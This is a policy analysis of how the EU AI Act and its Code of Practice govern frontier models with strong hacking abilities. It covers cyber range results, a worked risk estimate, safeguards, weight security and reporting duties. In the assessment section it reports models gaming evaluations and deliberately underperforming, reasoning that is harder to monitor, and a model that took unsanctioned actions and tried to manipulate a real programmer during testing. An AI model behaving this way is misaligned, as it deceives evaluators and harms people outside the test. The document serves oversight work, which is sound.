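AISI estimates that humans would need 20 hours to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, but this time was not measured. The range starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, and it has no defenders or defensive tools. The model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

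Zero Energy partly answered that question. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, 2026) describes a network whose design had gone through a security review. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it over five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT‑6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT‑6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

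AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the result does not measure what a member of the public could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is still important because many real companies have nobody watching at night, and a stolen model has no safeguards either.

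With so few attempts, the measured success rates are imprecise. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 12 in 12 with a rate above roughly 74%. The increase from 3 successes to 6 between the first and newer versions of Claude Mythos Preview could partly be luck, but the gap between GPT‑5.6 Sol and its successors on Zero Energy is almost certainly not.

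AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 later exceeded this trend. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, so the figures are least certain for the strongest models.

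Companies can test models on real software. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing, GPT‑6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean developer forum's account of OpenAI's announcement, a skilled researcher needs weeks to find one such browser flaw and about as long again to turn it into a complete attack. These findings are better evidence that a model can discover vulnerabilities and generate exploits than results from any simulated network, because the flaws were real.

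None of these results directly measures a large-scale attack, since each range run has one target. At $168 a run, attacks on 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000 in model use, which a criminal group could afford. This cost is only a partial indication of whether such an attack is feasible, because real networks differ from one another, defenders react once they notice the first victims, and providers may notice thousands of similar runs. An evaluation of large-scale attacks would need many different targets and someone trying to stop the attack.

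### From test results to a risk estimate

Risk modelling connects the test results to harm by tracing each step an attack would need. Signatories then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. Under the Code, they can express this estimate as a verbal rating such as "moderate", a matrix, or figures such as a percentage range multiplied by a range of damage in euros.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that many European hospitals use the same remote-access product. A small criminal group with ordinary hacking skills wants to find an unknown flaw in it, break into the hospitals and demand a ransom. The provider counts the attack as large-scale if the group disables at least 100 hospitals before the product's maker issues a fix.

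| Step, within one year | Without the model | With the model, safeguards off | With the model, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group attempts the attack | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| It gets past the safeguards | n/a | n/a | 10% |
| It finds and exploits an unknown flaw | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| It disables 100 hospitals before a fix | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| **The whole attack succeeds** | **0.2%** | **12%** | **1.2%** |

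Each percentage applies only if the steps above it have succeeded, so the provider multiplies them. With safeguards on, this gives 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

The 10% chance of getting past the safeguards is the provider's best guess. If the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, the probability of a successful attack ranges from 0.6% to 3.6% a year. Damage of EUR 2 million to EUR 10 million per hospital gives a severity of EUR 200 million to EUR 1 billion. The estimate for this scenario is therefore "0.6–3.6% a year × EUR 200 million–1 billion".

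A calculation like this can look more exact than it is. Its main use is to show which evidence supports which number. Tests on real software help estimate the chance of finding a flaw, and cyber ranges help estimate the chance of taking over a network. Neither provides much evidence about an attack on 100 hospitals at once, so the 50% in that row is mostly judgement. A reader who disagrees can change that figure and recalculate the result.

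### Tiers, the safety margin and the decision to proceed

A signatory needs criteria to decide whether the estimate is acceptable. For cyber offence, Measure 4.1 requires measurable systemic risk tiers defined in terms of capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory describes in its Safety and Security Framework what safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

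In the hospital example, a provider might define its second tier as the ability to exploit unknown flaws in well-maintained software without human help. It might then accept a model in that tier only if the chance of a large-scale attack is below 2% a year, in which case the best estimate of 1.2% would pass.

But the Code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. Since the upper estimate is 3.6%, the provider should not make a general release on these figures.

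Under Measure 4.2, signatories may continue developing, offering or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model and adding safeguards, and then assess it again. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that OpenAI had paused GPT‑6 Astra about a month before its September release because the model triggered safety protocols. Such a pause is in line with the Code, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the later decision to release the model was sound.

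The biggest weakness of this part of the Code is that signatories set their own limits. The Code sets no maximum probability or amount of damage, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has a reason to choose lenient limits. The Code's protection against this is that signatories must justify their limits to the AI Office, among others.

Leading companies also define their public cyber thresholds differently. The definitions below come from their 2025 policies. OpenAI still used its definition when it rated GPT‑6 Astra in September 2026, but Anthropic and Google may have changed theirs since.

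| Company | Cyber threshold in its 2025 policy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | **High:** the model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. **Critical:** with tools, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
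| Google | One level for cyber uplift: the model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold; the policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate and test |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, which makes them easier to test. Google's threshold depends on the harm that would follow, so applying it requires a risk model as well as test results. The two companies' labels are not directly equivalent. A signatory needs a measurable cyber tier in the Framework it gives the AI Office, even if its public policy has none.

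GPT‑6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the top cyber tier on the company's public scale. Earlier models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol, were rated High. Constantin reports that AISI considers its Zero Energy results to support the Critical rating for both Astra models. To satisfy Measure 4.1, OpenAI needs a further cyber tier that its models have not reached. Without one, it could not use its Framework to record that its next model is more dangerous than GPT‑6 Astra.

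The assessment continues after release. Signatories must monitor how people use the model and give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish unwelcome findings.

### How an assessment goes wrong

Evaluators probably most often underestimate a model by testing it with too little compute. AISI limits its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare models over time, and says this understates their ability. On the cyber ranges it allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. A provider that reports only results from a small token budget has not shown what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Other warning signs are a single attempt per task, basic tools, and refusals counted as failures.

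Time pressure can have the same effect. AISI tested GPT‑6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026. This is much less than the Code's 20 days, though AISI had already built the range and OpenAI also did its own testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. When outside tests finish this close to a release, the company may not have time to act on a bad result.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest time-horizon tasks every time, and GPT‑5.5 completed five of them every time, yet they scored 6 and 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones. Saturation is especially harmful when a provider uses the lighter route for "similarly safe or safer" models, because two models that both score 100% look equally safe. The provider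 could then avoid outside testing for a model that is much better at hacking. Scores near 100% in a report should count as a missing measurement unless the report also includes results from a harder test.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. The Code treats deliberate underperformance in a test as a form of deception and requires evaluators to minimise the risk. Evaluators can look for it in the model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. According to InfoQ, OpenAI reported a substantial decline in how well it could monitor GPT‑6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on this decline and on how the model games evaluations. A report that gives only final scores, without saying whether anyone read the model's reasoning or compared its behaviour in different settings, does not rule out deliberate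 underperformance.

Unrealistic targets can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A network without defenders makes the model look more dangerous than it would be against a company that watches for attacks, and a setup error can do the same. A simulation with unusual software may make it look weaker. The report should describe how the test environment differs from a real one, because the Code lists this as a way to show external validity. It should also account for runs that the evaluators left out. GPT‑6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every *completed* run, and readers need to know why the other runs stopped.

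More realistic tests carry risks of their own. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and tried to manipulate a real programmer. Evaluators who switch off a model's safeguards need to be sure that it cannot reach anyone outside the test.

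### Safeguards against misuse

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that suit the risk and the way the provider releases the model, and that hold up when people try to defeat them. The Code offers examples, and does not insist on any one of them. For cyber offence, the main options have different weaknesses:

| Safeguard | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model learns less about attack methods | Programmers and defenders need much of the same knowledge |
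| Monitoring and filtering requests and answers | The provider can block attacks and close accounts | Attackers can split an attack into harmless-looking pieces |
| Training the model to refuse | Casual misuse becomes harder | Clever prompts, or retraining of a downloaded model, can remove the refusals |
| Staged access | Fewer people can misuse the model | Users may be dishonest or lose control of their accounts |
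| Tools for defenders | Software makers can fix flaws before attackers find them | Many organisations install fixes late |

Requests for help with cyber offence are hard to filter because defenders and attackers ask for the same things. A hospital's security team and a ransomware group may both ask a model to find flaws in the hospital's remote-access software. Allowing all such requests helps the criminals, but blocking them all leaves the flaws in place. The Code encourages methods that target the risk while preserving beneficial uses, and notes that they take more technical effort.

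Staged access addresses this by limiting the model to vetted users at first. The provider then expands access gradually, depending on what its monitoring finds. For example, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. In the hospital scenario, vetting might reduce a criminal group's chance of getting usable access from 5–30% to 1–5%. The probability of a successful attack would then fall to 0.12–0.6% a year, below the provider's 2% limit.

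Those numbers depend on how well the provider vets its partners. It should check who the users are, which systems they have permission to test, and how they protect their accounts. It also needs logs that would reveal a partner attacking someone else's network. A list of well-known company names is weak evidence of good vetting, because a large company may give access to thousands of employees.

The provider should also decide in advance what would justify wider access. Good reasons might include test results showing that the filters withstand people paid to break them, or evidence that software makers have fixed the flaws the model found. Commercial demand is not a good reason, because it does not make the model safer.

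Staged access disadvantages everyone outside the programme. Large technology companies can use the model to fix their software while small hospitals and volunteer-run software projects wait. The head start is also temporary if another developer releases a similar model to the public. Vetting users does little to stop an agent from breaking into a system without being asked. To reduce that risk, the provider needs to limit what the agent can access, including during development, because Commitment 5 covers the model's entire lifecycle.

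If a signatory relies on safeguards to make the risk acceptable, Appendix 3.3 requires it to test them too, including under attack. In the hospital example, safeguards reduce the estimate from 12% to 1.2%, so the case for release depends almost entirely on them. AISI's Zero Energy results cannot show that the safeguards work, because they were off during the tests.

For a downloadable model, the provider should start from the 12% figure, because users can retrain the weights to remove refusals and run the model on their own computers, where the provider's filters and account checks do not apply.

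### Protecting the model's weights

Stealing the weights removes safeguards in the same way. If there were a 2% chance each year that the criminal group obtained stolen weights, this alone would add 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.24 percentage points, to the probability of the hospital attack, which is twice the lower estimate under staged access.

Measure 6.1 requires signatories to state which attackers their security should withstand. The goal must cover insiders and a reference attacker from outside, which Samwald and colleagues describe as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who:

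- spend several months on the operation
- have a budget of up to EUR 1 million
- already own major infrastructure for cyberattacks
- have no existing access to the company

This is a minimum, and Signatories must also include other attackers they expect, given what their models can do. The intelligence services of hostile states are obvious candidates for a model that can break into hardened networks. The definition is also based on people and money and doesn't mention AI, although ten professionals with a model like GPT‑6.2 Astra could presumably do far more than ten without one.

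Measure 6.2 then refers to the detailed list in Appendix 4. Among other things, signatories must:

- use multi-factor authentication and install software updates regularly
- keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights
- encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- review at least every six months which people and programs have access
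- check the backgrounds of staff who could reach unreleased weights
- run models in sandboxes, so that a model cannot copy its own weights elsewhere
- have a security team watch for intrusions, and have testers attack the defences

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It can also introduce the measures in stages as the model becomes more capable, but this is risky if capabilities rise faster than expected during training.

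The sandbox rule in Appendix 4 is meant only to keep a model's weights from getting out. A sandbox can do that and still let an agent attack other organisations over the internet, so signatories need to address that danger under Commitment 5.

Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. Neither this exemption nor the Act's test for high-impact capabilities makes clear how to treat a model that is strong only at hacking. The Code tells signatories to interpret its terms in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so they should compare cyber abilities separately before relying on the exemption.

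The exemption could apply to a leading model fairly soon. AISI found in 2025 that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on cyber tasks, and the gap had narrowed by February 2026. AISI warns that this does not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5. A provider that plans to relax its security under the exemption should therefore test the downloadable model directly, with the same tools and computing budget as its own model.

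## What developers must tell the AI Office before and after release

A provider must notify the Commission when it has, or knows it will have, a model above the compute threshold. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it also gives the AI Office its Safety and Security Framework, which covers all its models, and a Model Report on that model. It can then release the model in the EU without the AI Office's approval or a reply. Silence from the AI Office does not mean that it agrees with the risk assessment, and the Commission can still act later. Requiring approval would mean changing the Act.

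The Act itself requires only the notification, so that duty binds every provider. The Framework, the Model Report and their deadlines come from the Code, which is reproduced in full on an unofficial website, Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). Providers must file all these documents through EU SEND, a secure online platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

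### A worked calendar

Suppose a signatory is training its first model with systemic risk. On 1 September 2026 it learns that the model will cross 10^25 floating-point operations, and it plans to release it on 16 November. The calendar counts every day from Monday to Friday as a business day, including public holidays, because the Code does not define the term.

| Date | What the provider must do | Basis |
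|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2026 | Notify the Commission, at the latest | Act, Article 52(1) |
| 13 October | Confirm its Framework, within four weeks of notifying | Code, Measure 1.1 |
| 20 October | Give the AI Office access to the Framework, within five business days of confirming it | Code, Measure 1.4 |
| Before 16 November | Complete the full risk assessment | Code, Measure 1.2 |
| 16 November | Release the model and give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version | Code, Measure 7.7 |
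| 7 December | Deliver the full Model Report, if it used the optional delay of 15 business days | Code, Measure 7.7 |
| 16 May 2027 | Provide an updated Model Report, if this is still one of its most capable models | Code, Measure 7.6 |
| 16 November 2027 | Reassess the Framework, unless something requires this sooner | Code, Measure 1.3 |

The provider must also confirm the Framework at least two weeks before release. In this calendar that means by 2 November, so the October deadline comes first. An early preview could reverse the order. If the provider gave a company in Germany commercial access on 12 October, that would probably count as placing the model on the market. The Framework would then be due by 28 September and the Model Report by 12 October, five weeks before the public launch.

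The Code does not specify when the six months for the updated report begin. The calendar counts them from release, which is the cautious choice. Counting from the delayed report would give a due date of 7 June 2027.

All these dates are outer limits. Article 52(1) requires notification "without delay and in any event within two weeks", so a provider that has its figures ready on 2 September should not wait until the 15th. The five business days for the Framework run from the day the company confirms it, which is the day the Framework receives the approvals required by the company's own procedures. If the board approves it on 5 October, the AI Office should have access by 12 October.

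### What the notification reveals

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the notification should give the estimated training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations. It need not mention hacking, so the AI Office learns that a large model is coming but not whether the model can break into a network.

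In its FAQ on the AI Act, the European Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before they start a large pre-training run. A company planning a run well above the threshold would normally have to notify at that point, perhaps many months before release. The 11 weeks in the calendar fit a provider that discovers late in training that it will exceed the threshold.

Versions from the same pre-training run count as one model, so a new product name does not necessarily mean a new notification. The European Commission acknowledges that determining whether a release is a new model may require non-public technical details. It adds that a release now could still benefit from the transition period to August 2027 if the underlying model was on the market before August 2025. Outsiders therefore cannot conclude from a launch announcement alone that a provider has missed a filing.

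### What the Framework adds

The Framework must describe the risk tiers, their safeguards and the trigger points for lighter tests. It must also describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed.

Developers must also state in the Framework who at the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist of four responsibilities to cover: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. One way to meet the commitment is to give the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. For a model with strong hacking abilities, the Framework should show who can stop a release and whether that person's main job is to ship the product.

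METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a starting point for companies that have to write their own framework. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the Code and partly on California's frontier AI law.

Signatories must check at least every 12 months whether their Framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. They record any breaches and the reasons for them. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access only to the Framework and its updates, so the Office may have to ask for this internal assessment to learn that a company broke its own rules.

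### The two-week rule applies to the Framework

Some legal summaries give the impression that the AI Office has a finished risk assessment two weeks before release. For example, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, states that signatories must complete the full assessment and mitigation process two weeks before placing a model on the EU market.

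The two-week deadline in Measure 1.1 of the Code applies to confirming the Framework. Measure 1.2 requires the full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", but sets no minimum number of days. For example, a provider could finish its last cyber test on Friday 13 November, decide over the weekend that the risk is acceptable, and release the model on Monday.

Before release, the AI Office can count on having only the notification and, usually, the Framework. If a company confirms its Framework exactly two weeks ahead, the Office may get access to it only one week before release. Evidence about the particular model may not arrive until the day customers start using it.

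### What a Model Report must contain on cyber risk

The Model Report is the main source of evidence about a model. Signatories must provide it without redactions, except where national security law requires them. This exception could matter greatly for cyber risk because a government might classify the results of tests on critical infrastructure. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

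| Measure | Required content | Example for cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | How the provider developed the model, how people will use it, its versions and its system prompt (standing instructions) | Whether security firms get a version with fewer safeguards |
| 7.2 | Why the risks are acceptable, when that reasoning would fail, and how the company decided to proceed | The limit on large-scale attacks and the safety margin |
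| 7.3 | Risk estimates, test results and methods, sample outputs, safeguards and plans for the next six months | Success rates on cyber ranges, with the computing budget for each attempt |
| 7.4 | Available external reports, and why the company chose its evaluators or had none | A report from a government institute that tested the model |
| 7.5 | Material changes in the systemic risk landscape | A model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow |

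The reasons for proceeding, covered in Measure 7.2, deserve the closest reading. In the hospital example, the upper risk estimate fell below the provider's 2% limit only because access was restricted to vetted users, so the provider would have to explain why it trusts its vetting. It would also have to list conditions under which its reasoning would fail, such as criminals buying a vetted user's account. If the report lists no such conditions, or only improbable ones, it is harder to show later that circumstances have changed.

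Measure 7.3 requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place (1.2% in the hospital example) with the risk from the model at its full ability (12%). The report must also describe the safeguards' limitations.

Signatories must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a cyber range, a sample might be the full record of one attempted intrusion. These records can reveal problems that aren't visible in a score, such as the model refusing the task or finding a shortcut the evaluators left open by mistake.

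Five samples are too few to detect rare behaviour. If a model deliberately underperforms in 5% of its runs, the chance that five random samples contain no example is 0.95^5, or about 77%. The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can ask for more under the Code. The provider must also include any records that materially help to explain a risk, even if they were not among the random samples.

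Measure 7.5 concerns changes that could affect risk management more widely. The Code's examples include new ways to improve capabilities, and reasoning that is harder for humans to read. OpenAI has publicly disclosed a decline in its ability to monitor GPT‑6 Astra's reasoning, which is the kind of change this measure covers.

### The optional delay

A signatory may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, it must send an interim report "without delay", with the information from Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The AI Office would then know why the company considers the risk acceptable, but it might wait up to three weeks for the test results, sample outputs and details of the safeguards.

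The company must still complete its risk assessment before release, even if it delays sending the Model Report. Commitment 7 also requires signatories to create the report before placing the model on the market, so on a strict reading the delay applies only to delivery. A company that is still running its main cyber tests after release has broken the Code, even if it delivers the report on 7 December.

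### When a later discovery requires an update

Signatories must update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. They must repeat the full assessment, add to it where the earlier work no longer holds, and describe the changes in a changelog. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, such as giving it access to a new tool, they must finish the update before they make the change available. Otherwise, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time". Signatories must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

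The attack on HAWK can illustrate how this works when an ability is discovered after release. HAWK is a method for creating digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or program is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model worked for 60 hours and used about $100,000 of computing. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it.

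There appears to be no public information on whether Anthropic filed a Model Report for Mythos Preview, or on what any such report contained. This section therefore describes what the Code would require of a signatory in Anthropic's position, assuming its model was on the EU market.

Under Measure 7.6, the grounds for an update include a material change in the model's capabilities and developments suggesting that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The second ground would make it hard for the company to avoid an update by arguing that the model had not changed and that a researcher had only drawn out an existing ability.

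The answer then depends on the original report. If the company had assumed that its model could find new weaknesses in cryptography, and had accepted the risk because only vetted partners had access, the attack would largely confirm its assessment. If it had treated such work as beyond the model, or had tested the model with only a few hours of computing per task, it would need to re-examine its reasoning. Nobody used HAWK, which limits the immediate harm, but the same ability might work against a signature scheme that banks already rely on. An update seems right unless the original report clearly allowed for this ability, and a company that decides against one should record why.

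The lack of a fixed deadline is a weakness. The company must update its report within a reasonable time of learning of the grounds for an update, which may be weeks before it publishes anything. Even so, the AI Office could read about an attack in the news before it receives a revised report. The company also has some incentive to conclude that its old justification still holds, because an update can require a lot of new testing.

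The six-month update is a partial backstop. It applies only to a signatory's most capable models on the market, and any one of three exceptions removes it:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

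Because the first exception depends on changes to the model rather than new knowledge about it, a company in a case like HAWK could use the exception to skip the six-month update if the model had not changed. The company would still have to consider whether the discovery itself required an update.

### Voluntary briefings and early access

The AI Office can also learn about a model informally. A company may voluntarily brief officials on what its model can do, often before or around the time of release, or give them or another institution early access to test it. The European Commission encourages close informal cooperation during training, especially for models with systemic risk, and expects providers of those models to report proactively. Neither expectation creates a general duty to brief officials or give them access to a model before release.

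| Disclosure | What the AI Office learns | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The model's size in training compute | What the model can do |
| Framework | The company's limits and procedures | How a particular model performs |
| Model Report | Test results, safeguards and reasons for release | Results of tests the company chose not to run |
| Voluntary briefing | Early news of a new ability, with a chance to ask questions | Anything the company prefers not to raise |
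| Early access | How the model behaves in the AI Office's own tests | The company's internal reasoning and protection of the weights |

A briefing can be more useful than a filing when time is short, because a company could warn officials about a dangerous ability months before a Model Report is due. It could also tell them about a model that it keeps off the EU market and so might never have to report. But the company chooses whom to brief, when, and how much evidence to share. CMS understood from Politico's reporting that the EU had largely been left out of the discussions about Mythos. A company that gives a briefing also has no fixed duty to provide new results after six months.

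Briefings do not replace formal filings. In a Model Report, signatories may refer to information they have already given the AI Office in other reports or notifications instead of repeating it. A conversation leaves no document to refer to, so a company that wants to cite what it said in a briefing should follow up with a written account.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that safety work involves deciding what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels providers to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them.

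For signatories this is only partly right. They must justify their criteria for acceptable risk in the Framework and explain in the Model Report how they decided to proceed. Measure 10.1 also commits them to keep a record of key decisions, which the AI Office can request. But Martino Lena has identified a real problem with comparing companies. One might stop testing after ten failed attempts at a cyber range and another after a hundred. The Code does not require either to explain in its Model Report why it stopped, so the AI Office has to notice the difference and ask.

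### How providers have filed so far

Little has been published about what providers have submitted. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission said that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it. It did not say in that statement how many notifications or Model Reports it had received, or whether they were on time.

An AI Office official gave a less favourable account a few months earlier, in March, saying that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had been hesitant to share information, including in the mandatory summary of their training data (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission could not yet enforce the rules then, so the larger companies may have become more open since. Both accounts can also be true, because the AI Office can receive filings that contain less information than it wants.

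Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported at the end of July that OpenAI had outlined how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Such an outline is the company's own account and cannot establish that a particular Model Report was complete.

A Model Report is separate from a system card, the public document that many developers release with a model, though the two may overlap heavily. The AI Office should receive the full report, but Measure 10.2 requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Outsiders can check whether a summary exists and what it includes about cyber tests, but they usually cannot check when the AI Office received the full report.

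### Providers that have not signed

Non-signatories such as Meta have the same two weeks to notify the Commission, because that deadline comes from the Act. They do not have to write a Framework or a Model Report or meet the Code's own deadlines, but the Commission requires them to report their own measures and explain why these are adequate.

EU SEND has a separate category for these compliance reports, but the Commission's guidelines don't set a deadline for them or require an equivalent of the six-month update. A non-signatory could therefore release a model with strong hacking abilities before the AI Office has seen any test results. The Act still requires the developer to keep its technical documentation up to date and provide it on request, so the AI Office can ask for the results once it knows about the model.

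In its gap analysis, a non-signatory would have to explain how its reporting serves the purpose of the Code's deadlines. The simplest approach would be to have an equivalent of the Model Report ready on the day of release and send it to the AI Office without being asked.

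## How the Commission examines a capability it has been told about

When a provider tells the AI Office that its model has a new hacking ability, the Office can discuss it informally, demand documents, or test the model itself. By early December 2026 the Office had held talks and sent formal requests for information, but there is no public record of a formal test under Article 92.

In the hospital example, suppose a signatory says in a briefing that its newly released model found a previously unknown flaw in the remote-access product that many European hospitals use, and wrote a working exploit for it.

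### Three questions that a briefing can raise

Officials need different evidence to answer each of these questions:

- Does the provider comply with the Act? The AI Office would check whether the company tested the model thoroughly and chose suitable safeguards. Most of the evidence is in the company's own documents.
- Does the model pose a systemic risk at EU level? This depends on what the model can do, who can use it and how exposed European organisations are. The Office may have to test the model to find out.
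- Are the rules adequate? One company's case can provide evidence, but Articles 90 to 92 give the Commission powers over providers and models, and it cannot use them to change the law.

Whether a provider has broken the rules is a separate question from whether its model is dangerous. A provider might do everything the Code of Practice requires, including submitting a complete Model Report, and still have a model that could help criminals disable 100 hospitals. An alarming demonstration therefore does not prove an infringement. Another provider might break the rules by skipping its cyber tests on a model that turns out to be harmless.

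### Technical dialogue and the duty to cooperate

Most cases will probably begin with a technical compliance dialogue. The Commission said these talks would, "if anything, intensify" after August 2026. In the hospital case, Commission staff could ask within days which version of the model found the flaw, how much computing it used, who has access, and whether the product's maker knows.

Article 53(3) of the AI Act requires providers to cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission and national authorities when those bodies exercise their powers under the Act. The duty is broad, but it sets no deadlines and lists no documents, and a provider can argue that answering a particular question was not necessary. The Commission would find it harder to prove a lack of cooperation than a missed deadline.

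A company that answers informal questions well can avoid a formal request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology policy, said the first requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already held close dialogue with some. But friendly talks can continue for months without producing evidence. Officials can limit this risk by sending their questions in writing with a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, officials have a good reason to send a formal request.

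The AI Office may also learn of a capability from someone other than the provider. The European Commission has opened a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers and a separate channel for companies that build on the models. Reports made through these channels can include information that a provider left out of its briefing.

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Those fines do not apply in the same way to answers given in an informal conversation.

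A request works best when it is specific. In the hospital case, the Commission might ask for:

- the full record of the run that found the flaw
- the computing budgets of earlier tests that missed this ability
- the risk estimate before and after the discovery
- a list of customers who can use a version with fewer safeguards

A demand for "all information on cyber risk" would be much weaker, because the company could send thousands of pages and leave the Office to find the relevant ones.

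Providers can only supply information that they have or can compile. If nobody at the company has tested whether its filters would stop a criminal from repeating the attack, the Office will learn only that the test hasn't been done. Article 91 also requires any additional information the Office requests to be relevant to compliance, even if the Office is mainly worried about the risk. This should rarely prevent a request, because Article 55 makes assessing systemic risk one of the provider's duties.

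The Office moved from dialogue to formal requests in 2026 after it found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided were insufficient, as Constantin reports from Euronews.

### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

Article 90 lets the scientific panel send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions to be classified as a model with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority. That means 31 votes if all 60 members take part. The alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

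The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, after informing the AI Board. It does not have to act, but ignoring a reasoned warning from its own experts would be hard to justify.

Panel members can also seek information before they decide on an alert. One of them acts as rapporteur, and at least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must authorise seeking the information. The Commission then decides whether to send the provider a request.

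An alert from the scientific panel adds little when a provider has already briefed the AI Office fully. It is more useful when the provider has told the Office nothing, or when a model falls below the compute threshold, like the 40-billion-parameter model that turned out to be unusually good at hacking. Panel members might notice such a model's results in published tests and prompt the Commission to designate it as posing systemic risk.

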